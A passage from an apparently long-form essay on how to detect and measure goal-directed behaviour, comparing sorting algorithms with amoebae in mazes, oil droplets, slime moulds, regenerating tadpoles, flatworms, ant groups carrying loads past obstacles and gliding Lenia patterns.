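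The sorting list shows how much this can matter. "Every neighbouring pair in order" and "every pair in order" describe the same finished list, but when we used each as a goal for the next turn, the 4's move was the worst possible for one and the best possible for the other.

Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and see which way the other goes, and they move at the same time. If one mouse sees the other turn away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each decision now depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' method doesn't allow. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but the user has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

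This seems especially damaging for decentralised systems, in which every part affects others, but the loop itself isn't a problem for sorting lists. Each number responds to where the others already are, not to what they might do next, so a diagram that shows every turn separately contains no loops. The size of the calculation is a more serious obstacle. The mouse at the cliff could be in any of 40 squares, while 100 numbers can stand in more than 10^157 different orders. Scoring a whole list of that size would require a shortcut or an approximation.

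Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a model fits a system, but is still useful if people state their assumptions. They would rather simulate many agents together and look for features such as persistence, without first specifying the agents' goals. But Lee and McShea's measure of persistence requires specifying which moves are towards the goal, and the sorting list's score depends on whether those moves are judged by inversions or by sortedness.

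### Is a relative measure subjective?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure agency only relative to a frame of reference, by which they mean a set of decisions about four properties an agent is supposed to have.

An agent needs a boundary, but when someone feels their way with a stick, we could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, but Kenton and colleagues' method can give different answers about whether it is, depending on which variables we include. Finally, an agent must have a goal, but a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and any behaviour fits a goal that values every outcome equally.

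Finally, an agent must adapt. A system with a fixed response to each input adapts only in the sense that its output changes when its input does. A number that follows bubble sort is such a system.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical so far, and they do not formally define a frame or give a proof.

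A measure can be relative to a frame without being subjective, as velocity is. Suppose a passenger walks forwards at 5 kilometres an hour through a train travelling at 100. She is moving at 5 relative to the train and at 105 relative to the track, and once we choose the frame, anyone can check her speed. In the same way, anyone who scores the 4's swap for sortedness after one turn, counting a worse-than-random choice as negative, will get −0.69.

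However, we know much more about frames for velocity than about frames for agency. We add 100 to convert the passenger's speed from one frame to the other, and some facts are the same in both, such as how quickly she is catching up with the person ahead of her. For agency we have only fragments of such a theory. MacDermott and colleagues' score stays the same when we rescale a goal, and their result about tomorrow and next week connects two horizons. But we have no rule for calculating the 4's score for sortedness from its score for inversions.

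The comparison with velocity also suggests that "arbitrary" is too strong. We lose nothing by measuring the passenger's speed relative to the track instead of the train, because we can convert one to the other. But some goals help us predict a system's behaviour much better than others. Abel and colleagues joke that a rock may have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, but this doesn't help us predict where it will roll. They suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. If people agreed to do that, the result would still depend on the frame, but they would have a reason for choosing it.

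*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, so agency could no longer be objective. But a passenger's speed isn't a feature of the passenger alone either. It depends on the reference frame, and we can still measure it objectively.

The paper proposes dividing information processing into three ordered classes and reserving genuine agency for systems capable of the highest. This criterion may well depend less on an observer's choice of goal. But we still have to choose a system before we can ask how it processes information from outside, and Abel and colleagues would count that choice as part of the frame. In the sorting program, a single number receives information about its neighbours, but the whole list receives none from outside.

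## What do cells do when the direct route is blocked?

In bubble sort, a number that meets a wall stops there. Some living cells get past walls, but some oil drops do too, so getting past a wall isn't enough to show that a cell was pursuing something on the other side. We also need to know whether the cell moved away from its target on the way, whether the obstacle caused this, and whether the cell still got through when researchers removed whatever was guiding it.

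### Amoebae that avoid dead ends

*Dictyostelium* is a soil amoeba that crawls towards higher concentrations of cyclic AMP (cAMP), a chemical that starving amoebae use as a signal to gather. An amoeba compares how much cAMP it detects at its front and rear, and can respond to a difference of about 1 percent. An enzyme on its surface breaks cAMP down.

In *Seeing around corners*, Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues (2020) put these amoebae at one end of microscopic mazes. They filled each maze evenly with cAMP, so there was no gradient to follow at the start, and connected the correct path to a large reservoir of cAMP. The amoebae destroyed the cAMP around them, which soon left more ahead of them than behind, and they moved forward.

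At each junction, one branch led towards the reservoir and the other was a dead end. cAMP spread out of both branches towards the amoebae. The reservoir kept supplying the open branch, but nothing refilled the closed one. If the closed branch was short, it had lost nearly all its cAMP before the first amoebae reached the junction. The amoebae then followed the rising concentration into the open branch, so they avoided the dead end without any of them having visited it.

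In simulations, fewer than 10 percent of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 micrometres, while 40 percent entered dead ends longer than 600 micrometres. The time a branch takes to drain grows with the square of its length, so a 600-micrometre branch takes nearly six times as long to drain as a 250-micrometre one. Real amoebae behaved much as the simulations predicted.

Tweedy and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing cAMP with a similar chemical that the amoebae can't break down, and the amoebae made almost no progress. The researchers also used a mutant strain that doesn't produce its own cAMP, so the amoebae can't have been signalling the route to one another.

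The spread of the chemical explains some of the results that look like good judgement. Slower cells made fewer mistakes in the simulations because the dead end had more time to drain. When two branches led equally well to the reservoir, the amoebae divided evenly between them. They didn't need to count one another, because a crowded branch loses cAMP faster, which makes the other branch more attractive to the next arrivals.

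An amoeba that takes the open branch isn't retreating in any interesting sense, because it moves toward higher concentration all the way, even if the corridor bends away from the reservoir.

Some amoebae did turn back in another set of mazes, where the dead end contained a small well of cAMP. If this well was close to the junction, it supplied more cAMP there than the distant reservoir did, and the amoebae entered the dead end, an effect Tweedy and colleagues call a chemotactic mirage. In mazes of intermediate design, the signal from the reservoir was strong enough for some amoebae to turn back.

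These reversals are detours if the amoebae's goal is to reach the reservoir, but the mirages are evidence that it isn't. Like the candle held under a thermostat's sensor, the mirages separate what the system senses from the goal we might attribute to it. The amoebae followed the supply of cAMP at the junction, so someone who assumed that they were trying to reach the reservoir would have made the wrong prediction in exactly those mazes where following that supply did not lead there.

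### Oil droplets in a maze

In 2010, István Lagzi and colleagues showed that a droplet of oil can also solve a maze. They filled the maze with an alkaline liquid and put acid-soaked gel at the exit. The droplet contained a fatty acid that made its surface tension depend on how alkaline the surrounding liquid was. As acid spread from the gel, the surface tension became uneven, and the resulting flows pushed the droplet towards the acid, so that it reached the exit by the shortest path.

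The acid had already spread through every corridor, so the droplet did not have to search. The acid couldn't pass through the walls, so its concentration depended on distance from the source along the corridors, not in a straight line. A droplet that always moves towards more acid will therefore follow the shortest route. The droplet is like a ball rolling down a bowl, except that diffusion created the slope. It never moves backwards if we measure its progress by acidity.

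Living cells behave rather like this when an experimenter supplies the gradient. *A Worldwide Competition to Compare the Speed and Chemotactic Accuracy* describes a maze test of *Dictyostelium* and HL60 cells, which are human cells that resemble a type of white blood cell. The probability that a cell took the better of two paths fitted the equation

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Here d is the difference in steepness between the two gradients, and T describes how random the cell's movements are. The paper calls T an effective temperature because physicists use equations of this form for particles that heat moves randomly between higher and lower energies. T was 0.28 for *Dictyostelium* and 0.61 for HL60. If d is 0.5 in the paper's units, a *Dictyostelium* cell takes the better path about 86 percent of the time and an HL60 cell about 69 percent.

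That equation shows that we can predict these choices without mentioning a goal, though it doesn't show that a cell is a particle. Tweedy's amoebae are different because they made the gradient themselves. *Self-Generated Gradients Yield Exceptionally Robust Steering Cues* explains that cells that use an enzyme to break down an attractant can lower a concentration that is too high for them to read, and can make more of the enzyme when they need it. The droplet in Lagzi's maze has no comparable way to adjust.

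### A trap that gradients lead into

Following a gradient works in these mazes only because the chemical has to go round the same walls as the cell. *"Self-Assisted" Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments* simulates a cell in a maze whose walls let the chemical through. In places, the concentration then rises towards corners and dead ends, where a cell that follows it exactly can get stuck. To escape, the cell has to move in a direction other than up the gradient. This is much closer to Romeo's situation at the wall, and a system that only follows the gradient will behave like James's magnets.

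The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can escape from such a trap. It is a single cell with many nuclei, and it can grow into a network of yellow tubes that covers a dish. It became famous for solving mazes, but as Tweedy and colleagues point out, it does so by growing down every branch at once and then withdrawing from the useless ones. This method depends more on having a large body than on taking a detour.

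In 2012, Chris Reid and colleagues gave *Physarum* a harder problem. They put sugar behind a U-shaped barrier whose open side faced the slime mould. The sugar attracted the slime mould straight ahead into the trap. To reach the food, it had to come back out and go round the barrier.

*Physarum* leaves a trail of slime as it crawls, and it avoids slime-covered ground as long as there is clean ground to move to. Inside the trap, the slime mould gradually covers the area with its trail. The remaining clean ground lies outside, so avoiding its own slime both keeps it from searching the same place twice and leads it out.

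Reid's team tested this by coating the whole surface with slime in advance, so that a slime mould's trail no longer showed where it had been. They kept the sugar and the barrier the same. On a clean surface, 96 percent of the slime moulds reached the food, compared with 33 percent on the coated one. The trail clearly matters, but a third reached the food without it, perhaps because a large cell that spreads in many directions sometimes finds the way round by chance.

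*Physarum* therefore passes two of the tests that bubble sort failed. First, it moves away from the sugar even when progress is measured by the concentration it senses, the measure that suits its way of moving. Second, it does so because the barrier has kept it in one place long enough to cover the ground with its trail. None of the sorting rules has anything quite like this trail. The closest is the moving target in selection sort, which lets a failed swap affect the next attempt.

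It is less clear that the slime mould leaves the trap in order to reach the sugar. *Physarum* avoids its own slime while exploring, whether or not food is nearby, so it would probably leave an empty trap too. A control like the one with the cuttlefish would remove the sugar once the slime mould was inside. If it left just as quickly, the slime trail alone could explain its departure. Its later approach to the sugar would still depend on the sugar, and natural selection may well have favoured the combination of avoiding slime and approaching sugar because it helps slime moulds find food.

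*Physarum* also keeps a record of past food inside its body. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of its cognition, describes how tubes close to food thicken because the cell releases a softening agent there, while more distant tubes shrink. The review treats this as a memory of where the food was, which could help the slime mould when it finds food in the same direction again. Okasha, however, is looking for a representation of an endpoint, and this record only represents the past.

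*On Having No Head* suggests a different reason to associate the slime mould with goals: *Physarum* physically carries out a minimisation principle when it finds efficient routes. The paper offers this as a "base case" for understanding goal-directed activity. But light also follows a minimisation principle when it bends on entering a pond, so it would belong in the base case too. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* describes how the slime mould solves problems. Muscle-like structures in its tubes contract and relax rhythmically, pushing the fluid inside back and forth, and it solves problems through changes in this rhythm.

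### What the droplets lack

Avoiding a trail doesn't require a living cell either. In 2017, Chenyu Jin and colleagues described oil droplets that swim in soapy water. The droplets use up fresh soap as they move and head towards places with more of it, so they turn away from their own trails. When the researchers sent droplets one after another through a branching channel, each tended to take the branch the previous one had not taken, much as crowding divided the amoebae between two branches. The tendency faded as the trail spread out.

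A next experiment would be to put such a droplet in a U-shaped trap. If it escaped by avoiding its own trail, we could no longer take escape alone as a sign that the slime mould has a goal.

The important differences between a cell and a droplet still lie in how the behaviour comes about. The laws of surface tension determine which way an uneven concentration pushes a droplet. In an amoeba, a chain of receptors and other proteins connects the concentration to the movement, and a mutation can break that chain and leave an amoeba that crawls but no longer steers. Nagel's criterion for goal-directed behaviour requires that the disturbance and the response could have varied separately, so the amoeba meets it and the droplet doesn't.

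Cells also have this machinery because it helped their ancestors survive. Nothing comparable explains why a droplet moves towards acid, although a chemist did choose its ingredients. An amoeba also dies if it never finds food, a risk that a droplet doesn't face because it isn't alive. This difference matters for Jaeger's idea of a goal but has little bearing on the maze experiments, since cAMP is a signal and not food.

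We might not be able to tell cells from droplets by their tracks through a maze alone. Anyone who attributes goals to the cells but not the droplets has to rely on differences in their mechanism or history.

### Tadpoles with misshapen faces

The sorting lists are modelled more on tadpoles than on amoebae or slime moulds. Zhang and colleagues cite the recovery of tadpoles with scrambled faces as an example of "closed-loop control and error-minimization".

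Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, produced tadpoles with abnormal faces by interfering with a pump that moves hydrogen ions out of embryonic cells. Over several months, misplaced jaws and branchial arches, the structures that support the gills, became more normal in shape and position. To get there, they moved in significantly different ways than usual.

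The unusual movements are the best evidence for error correction, because a misplaced jaw that moved the way jaws normally do would end up in the wrong place. *Bioelectric networks* makes the stronger claim that the organs take new paths "as needed" to produce a normal frog face.

A larger study complicates this picture. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues damaged faces in four ways and measured the results between stages 45 and 49 of tadpole growth. Three of the treatments were drugs or alcohol. The fourth was a synthetic molecule, injected into one side of the embryo, that hinders cartilage from forming.

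| Treatment | What the researchers counted | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severely malformed cartilage | More than 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severely malformed cartilage | 24% | 12% |
| Cartilage-blocking molecule | Any malformed cartilage | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severely malformed or missing cartilage | 90–98% | 90–98% |
| None | Any malformed cartilage | At most 10% | At most 10% |

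Thioridazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, caused the defects that recovered best. On average, the angle between the nostrils and the midline of the head began more than 10 degrees from normal and ended within 3 degrees. Tadpoles treated with ICI 118,551, a drug that acts on adrenaline receptors, did not recover. Some of their cartilage was missing, and Pinet and colleagues conclude that tadpoles at this age can reshape existing cartilage but can't make a missing piece.

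This recovery happened before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs. It also happened when a drug stopped them from producing thyroid hormone, which controls that change. Their faces were therefore approaching that of a normal tadpole of the same age, not yet that of a frog.

The resemblance to the sorting lists is also looser than the word "scrambled" suggests. Pinet and colleagues measured the shapes of eyes and cartilages and the angles of nostrils and mouths, but did not report organs in the wrong order along the body, the problem a sorting list solves.

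Neither tadpole study presents its results as delayed gratification. The faces moved closer to normal on most of the measures that Pinet's team reported. In tadpoles injected with the cartilage-blocking molecule, however, the left corner of the mouth became more abnormal while the right corner improved. The injection was on the left, so lasting damage is a simpler explanation than a sacrifice that let the right side recover. A face could have worsened temporarily between measurements without anyone noticing. Even so, the animals that inspired the sorting model provide no clear example of the backward step that made the lists seem intelligent.

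### Growth or correction?

A defect can become less noticeable as an animal grows. Suppose a nostril is far enough out of place to make its angle wrong by 10 degrees. If the head doubles in size and the nostril stays the same distance out of place, the angle will be wrong by only about 5 degrees. The head would have to grow to more than three times its original size to bring the error below 3 degrees. A tadpole's length only roughly doubles between these stages, so growth could account for much of the improvement in the nostrils but probably not all of it.

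Ordinary tadpoles also became more alike as they grew, which suggests that recovery is part of normal development and not a special response to damage. Pinet and colleagues see this as evidence that every tadpole has a mechanism that can recognise misaligned features. But balls released at different points in a bowl also get closer together as they roll down, without detecting any error, so the tadpoles' convergence doesn't show whether any tissue detects one.

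Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) provide a better comparison in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, which compared thioridazine with ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms. Both produced misshapen faces by stage 45. The thioridazine defects largely corrected themselves, while the ivermectin defects persisted or got worse. In the ivermectin tadpoles, the eyes were normally shaped at stage 45 but misshapen by stage 49, and one of the jaw cartilages became more abnormal in every animal.

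So a misshapen face doesn't become normal just because a tadpole gets older. The result also contradicts the earlier work's assumption that tadpoles can begin to repair any defect as long as no structure is missing. The experiment needs repeating, because Jones and colleagues based each cartilage measurement on one batch of 24 to 30 animals per treatment. Ivermectin may also have kept harming the tissues after the researchers removed it, which would explain why normal eyes became abnormal.

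### Does the body store a target?

Tissues could correct their errors without storing a record of the correct face. A thermostat stores one setting for the whole room, but each tissue in a face might respond only to its neighbours, and a normal face might be the arrangement in which these responses balance.

If biologists mix cells from two embryonic tissues, the cells often separate, with one tissue surrounding the other. In the 1960s, Malcolm Steinberg explained this by differences in how strongly the cells stick together, and compared it to the separation of oil and water. The same arrangement appears if two intact pieces of tissue touch and one spreads over the other, so local interactions can bring the cells to the same end state by two routes, without any record of what it should look like.

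Defenders of a stored target can point to cases that seem harder to explain this way. *Bioelectric networks* describes newts with abnormally large cells. Their kidney tubules are the normal size because fewer cells make up the wall, and when the cells are enormous, a single cell bends round to form the tube. The result is the same even though the cells produce it by different means. But a mechanism that regulated the width of the tube would be enough to do this, and it wouldn't need any information about the rest of the newt.

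Flatworms provide the strongest evidence. In 2017, Fallon Durant and colleagues cut up flatworms and briefly treated the pieces with a chemical that blocks communication between neighbouring cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. The others looked normal, but when the researchers cut these up later, without repeating the treatment, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The treatment had made a lasting change in the normal-looking worms without altering their visible anatomy, much as we can change a thermostat's setting before the room gets any warmer.

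The change could be to a plan of the whole body or to something simpler, such as a switch that determines whether a wound grows a head or a tail. A faulty switch would explain why identical-looking pieces from the same worms grew in two different ways. To show that worms store a plan, researchers would have to make more specific changes to it, such as one that produces a head of a chosen size in a chosen place.

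Both sides can also explain the ivermectin result. Levin's group holds that patterns of voltage across cells help to store the target, and ivermectin changes those voltages, so it may have damaged the target or the cells' ability to read it. Someone who favours local interactions can say that ivermectin damaged the tissues that have to interact. Jones and colleagues found far fewer nerves in the ivermectin tadpoles, and suspect that the nervous system helps to start the repair. They also cite earlier work in which ivermectin-treated animals grew extra nerves after surgery, which suggests that some capacity for repair survives but does not respond to the defect.

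Other details suggest that several local processes repair the face, rather than one process that compares the whole face with a plan. In the thioridazine tadpoles, some facial muscles recovered while the cartilage next to them did not. Pinet and colleagues saw tadpoles in which one misshapen eye improved greatly and the other didn't. They also found that a drug that imitates dopamine kept the nostrils from returning to their proper angle, though the eyes still recovered. These results aren't decisive, because a single plan could still guide tissues that differ in how well they can follow it.

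Vandenberg and colleagues themselves proposed a fairly local mechanism, in which a facial structure measures its position relative to nearby organs and adjusts it. This closed loop may be enough to explain the unusual movements. It doesn't require any tissue to compare the whole face with a stored picture, just as no single step in bubble sort requires checking the whole list.

Researchers could test this by moving the organs that surround a correctly placed nostril and holding them there. The nostril should leave its proper place to follow them if it measures its position only from its neighbours, but stay where it is if it has access to a plan of the whole head.

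## What do ant groups and artificial collectives do at an obstacle?

Longhorn crazy ants are about three millimetres long, and groups of them carry dead insects much larger than themselves back to the nest. Obstacles that a single ant can usually get past often block the load. If the group carries the load into a dead end that opens away from the nest, the ants must first move away from the nest to get home. Ants can't explain why they turned back, but researchers can close the exit, keep other ants out or tie the load to a string, and see what the group does then.

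### Out of a dead end

McCreery, Dix and colleagues (2016), in *Collective strategy for obstacle navigation during cooperative transport by ants*, gave foraging ants small pieces of tuna. Once a group was carrying a piece toward the nest, the researchers put one of three Lego obstacles in its path: a straight wall, a cul-de-sac or a trap. The cul-de-sac had side walls, so the group had to move away from the nest to get out. The trap looked like the cul-de-sac until the group was inside and the researchers closed it with a door.

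The groups got past the obstacle in all 22 trials with the wall and all 19 with the cul-de-sac. The wall took them one minute on average and the cul-de-sac six. In the cul-de-sac they travelled 6.3 times as far as they would have by following its edge.

A simple rule would be to head for the nest, follow the edge of anything in the way, and head for the nest again as soon as possible. A group using that rule would never leave the cul-de-sac, because after a few steps back along a side wall it could head for the nest again, which would return it to where it had been stuck. The real groups moved left and right near the back wall at first, then carried the tuna further from it the longer they were stuck. McCreery and colleagues left the final, successful run out of this analysis, so the trend isn't just a result of success coming last.

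The trap resembles the door that never opened in the cuttlefish experiment, because retreating could not help. In the trap, the ants' backward runs became shorter over time instead of longer. Groups slowed early, some ants let go, and the load stood still 24% of the time, compared with less than 2% in the cul-de-sac. We would expect this if the ants retreat in order to get out and stop when they can't.

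But the door also kept other ants from coming in, and McCreery and colleagues suggest that the carriers could have noticed this instead. Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, have evidence that it matters whether other ants can come in. They used wedge-shaped traps that the load could not leave. Some had sides made of cubes with gaps that let single ants through, and others had solid plastic sides. The group explored the trap significantly less when the sides kept single ants out. The load was stuck in both kinds of trap, so the presence of a way out can't explain the difference. The door in the earlier experiment may have had the same effect, in which case the carriers need not have recognised that retreating was pointless.

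### How a load keeps its direction

Most of the other experiments on these ants come from Ofer Feinerman's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, which has also worked out how the carriers coordinate. An ant that has just taken hold of the load knows where the nest is and pulls that way, but it loses its bearings within tens of seconds. It then follows the load's motion, which it feels through its grip, and tends to pull if it is at the front and lift if it is at the back. A few informed ants can therefore steer the load while the others keep it moving in whatever direction it is already going.

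When nothing is in the way, both kinds of carrier mostly push in the same direction. In *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport*, Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2021) separated their effects by tethering the load with a thin string. Once the string was taut, the load couldn't get closer to the nest and could only move sideways along an arc. It swung regularly back and forth across the direction of the nest. The same kind of sideways motion takes a load to the edge of a solid barrier and around it.

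The ants could produce these swings without noticing an obstacle. A carrier has no simple way to tell the string's tension from the pull of other ants. A model of how these ants carry loads over open ground produced the same swings once the researchers added a string to it. The researchers also tethered and released the same load repeatedly, and found no sign that the ants followed different rules when it was tethered. The swings appeared in groups of around five ants, but not in groups of one to three.

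We can see why from a simplified version of the model. If we leave out a small term and choose convenient units, the load's speed along the arc, v, settles at a value that satisfies

v = a tanh(v) − g sin(θ)

Here θ is the angle between the load and the nest direction, g is the strength of the informed ants' pull, and a is how strongly the other carriers keep the load moving, which increases with the number of carriers. At low speeds tanh(v) is close to v, and at high speeds it levels off at 1, which reflects the limited force that a given number of ants can exert.

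Suppose a is 2 and g is 1. When the load passes the nest direction, the informed ants exert no sideways pull on it, but it is still moving at a speed of about 1.9. It continues until their sideways pull exceeds 0.53, at about 32 degrees, and then quickly reverses. In a small group, where a is less than 1, the load's only steady speed at the nest direction is zero, so it only jitters there.

If a is 2 and g is 0.5, the informed ants never pull hard enough to reverse the load, so it should move in full circles. Gelblum and colleagues tested this prediction by replacing the string with a light, stiff rod. Large loads did move in full circles, heading away from the nest for half of each one.

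The carriers tend to go along with the load's motion, which gives the load something like the momentum that took the ball over the bump. This can take the load away from the nest, whether or not that helps it get past the obstacle.

It may also explain some of what happened in the cul-de-sac. More ants tend to join a stuck load, so a group can grow large enough to start swinging without any ant changing its behaviour. Perhaps the retreats became longer in the cul-de-sac because the groups grew, and shorter in the trap because ants let go. McCreery and colleagues counted the carriers every 15 seconds, so they could check this.

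Keeping the same direction can stop a group from being misled by its informed members. *Bi-stability in cooperative transport by ants in the presence of obstacles* (Ron, Pinkoviezky and colleagues, 2018) studied a barrier with a hole big enough for an ant but too small for the load. An ant that pulls towards the hole is pulling along a route home that it could take but the load could not. In the paper's model, the load can either settle near the hole or sweep back and forth along the barrier. Smaller groups with smaller loads spent more time near the hole, as the model predicted.

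### A field of cubes

To test ants on ground more like a stony field, Gelblum, Fonio and their team scattered small cubes at random over a board 70 centimetres long. The ants had to carry a ring two centimetres across that smelled of cat food. They could walk between the cubes, but the ring often couldn't fit. They still solved mazes in which the ring's centre couldn't enter up to 55% of the board. When that share is above about 60%, there is usually no route for the ring.

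The team compared the ants with a simulated ring that rolls downhill among pegs while random forces push it around. They adjusted this "pinball" model to match the ants' movement on an empty board. It is a useful null model because it includes only a pull towards the nest and noise. The model did about as well as the ants when the cubes were sparse, but worse when groups of cubes formed traps. The ants spent a larger share of their time moving away from the nest when they were inside these traps than when they were outside them.

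Changing the noise level or picking a new random direction when the simulated ring got stuck didn't close the gap, but using information from further away nearly did. In this version, if the ring had moved less than two millimetres towards the nest in three seconds, the program examined up to ten centimetres of the obstacle's edge, then pushed the ring for about four and a half seconds in a direction that led around the obstacle.

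The researchers chose ten centimetres because about 99% of the ants near a stuck load were within that distance. These free ants walk around the area, and any that takes hold of the load can steer the group along a possible route. A route wide enough for an ant may be too narrow for the load, but other ants will soon suggest different routes.

Gelblum and colleagues also proved that a walker in a large, random maze that is not too dense can stay close to the shortest path by looking ahead a distance that grows only with the logarithm of the maze's size. These ants forage over about ten metres, which is 1,000 times the size of a one-centimetre obstacle. Since log₂(1,000) is about 10, that would mean looking about ten centimetres ahead. The match is only rough, because the proof does not specify the constant that multiplies the logarithm.

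Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that collective motion helps the ants roll a load over rocks, while individual ants free it from dead ends. McCreery's results only partly fit this. Of the 19 turns that led out of the cul-de-sac, six happened as a new ant joined, two as an ant left, and 11 had no visible cause. Some of the 11 may have been swings like those on the string, which can reverse without a new ant. Others may have been responses to ants that passed by without taking hold.

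Scent is another possible influence. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information*, also from Feinerman's laboratory, reports that ants help guide the load with short scent trails near it. McCreery and colleagues did not see the halting walk typical of ants laying a recruitment trail, so scent may matter more in some settings than in others.

### Moving a piano

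A group's abilities are hard to compare with those of its members because they rarely face the same problem. Carrying a load is an exception, since researchers can make the same puzzle in different sizes. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) did this for ants and people in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. They used a version of the "piano movers puzzle", a classic robotics problem about getting an awkward object through a confined space (Weizmann Institute of Science, *Ants vs. Humans*). The T-shaped object had to pass through two narrow slits connecting three chambers. The researchers tested single ants and groups of about seven and about 80, and single people and groups of six to nine and of 26.

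Ants did better at the puzzle in larger groups, but people did not. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that a group of people who could communicate did about as well as its average member. When the researchers restricted communication, groups of people tended to choose the most obvious move, and did worse. But Feinerman told the magazine Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does.

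Dreyer and colleagues attribute the ants' improvement to a memory held by the group. It kept the load moving in the same direction for longer, so the ants were less likely to repeat a mistake. A single ant that backs away from a slit may soon head for the nest again and return to the same slit, while a large group keeps going for longer and is more likely to end up somewhere new. Czaczkes (2025), in *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants*, calls the discovery of this memory "extremely exciting".

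In the model of the tethered load, the group can fairly be said to remember the direction in which it is moving, much as a spinning top keeps the direction in which someone spun it. But nothing in the model records where the load has been or which routes have failed. The ants' memory is unusual because it depends on how they respond to one another, so it can outlast the departure of any one ant.

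### Whose goal is it?

Bringing the food home and getting around the obstacle are different goals, and the evidence for them is different.

An ant that has just joined the group knows where the nest is and pulls towards it. If having a goal requires an inner state that represents it, this ant is the best candidate. A carrier that no longer knows where the nest is follows the load anywhere. The group's motion preserves a direction, but with the stiff rod this direction could point away from the nest as easily as towards it, so the preserved direction doesn't represent the nest.

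Still, when the load drifts, new ants correct its course by taking hold and pulling it back towards the nest. No single ant does this for the whole journey, so we can reasonably say the group has the goal of bringing the food home, if we count the free ants around the load as part of the group. The carriers alone would probably lose that goal within a minute or so, as the last informed ants lost track of the nest's direction.

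We could test this by letting a group carry its load onto open ground, then removing every free ant nearby so that no newcomers could join. If the carriers still brought the load home, they must have stored the nest's direction between them. If they kept moving together but no longer tended towards the nest, the direction must have come from newcomers.

We have less reason to think that the ants or the group have the goal of getting around the obstacle. In the model, the newcomers pull towards the nest, the other carriers follow the motion, and neither responds to an obstacle as such. The group makes the same swings when the load is tethered by a string and there is no way around. A free ant that steers the load along its own route may do more, but we don't know whether it is trying to help the load past the obstacle or just going home.

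A better test of the detour would use two cul-de-sacs whose side walls let single ants through. The load could get out of one but not the other. If groups made the same retreats in both, the retreats would depend on being stuck and on the traffic of other ants, not on whether retreating could free the load. If groups retreated further only where the load could escape, we would have to ask how they found out that it could, and the detour would look much more like the group's own goal.

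Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, describe another case in which an individual's task differs from the group's result. While some ants carry a large load, others remove small debris from the path between the load and the nest, which shortens the journey. The full title calls this "goal-directed behavior emerging from collective cognition". But an ant can clear debris without itself knowing about the load or foreseeing that a cleared path will help the carriers.

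Other ants may divide the work differently. *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants* contrasts the "follow-the-leader" strategy of longhorn crazy ants with a "wisdom-of-the-crowd" mechanism in weaver ants, where the load's direction reflects the efforts of many carriers. The goal of such a group would be harder to distinguish from its members' goals, because they would usually match.

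### Patterns that survive obstacles

Researchers have to infer the rules ants follow from their behaviour. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) studied Lenia, a system whose rules they knew completely. Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life, so its cells can take values between on and off. Some Lenia rules produce blobs that glide across the grid by growing at the front and dying away at the back.

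The researchers added obstacles that block a blob's growth. The blob can't detect them from a distance, and they affect it only by deforming it on contact. Gliding blobs that people had found by hand in earlier work often fell apart when they hit an obstacle.

To find tougher blobs, Hamon and colleagues wrote a program that picks a target position and adjusts Lenia's rule and the starting pattern until a compact blob ends up near the target after 50 steps. The program then picks another target, usually a little further away, and starts from a rule and pattern that worked earlier. Later targets lie among randomly placed obstacles, so a blob that breaks up on contact or stops moving scores badly.

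The program saved 1,600 combinations of a rule and a starting pattern. Of these, 486 produced moving blobs, and 261 of those counted as "sensorimotor agents". A random search with the same number of simulations, 117,000, found 30 moving blobs, 20 of which counted as agents. The program therefore found about 13 times as many agents, although they were not independent, since many developed from earlier ones.

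Hamon and colleagues define sensorimotor agency as the ability to move around, react coherently to obstacles and stay intact. In practice, they count a blob as a sensorimotor agent if it moves and survives more than 95% of their basic obstacle tests, where surviving means ending the test as a single, coherent blob. It doesn't have to reach anything or get past the obstacle, so a blob that bounced off and drifted away would count. They measure speed among obstacles separately, which better indicates whether a blob can get through.

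Their program selected for this behaviour. The researchers write that the training rewards blobs for recovering from damage and continuing to move, and blobs trained without obstacles turned out less robust. The ability to survive obstacles is emergent in the sense that no single cell has a rule for going around anything, and the blob's reaction comes from many cells changing together. But unlike the clusters in the sorting lists, it isn't emergent in the sense of appearing without being selected for.

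The random search gives some support to the stronger claim. Two-thirds of the moving blobs it found passed the obstacle test, compared with 54% of those from the trained search. With only 30 blobs, the difference could be chance, and the trained group includes early blobs that had not yet met obstacles. Even so, the result suggests that a blob stable enough to keep moving can often survive obstacles without being trained to.

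The best-trained blobs also did things that the program had not selected for. They survived when cells updated at random times or when the researchers changed the blob's size. They got past hand-drawn walls and dead ends, though fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. Some attracted one another or produced new blobs.

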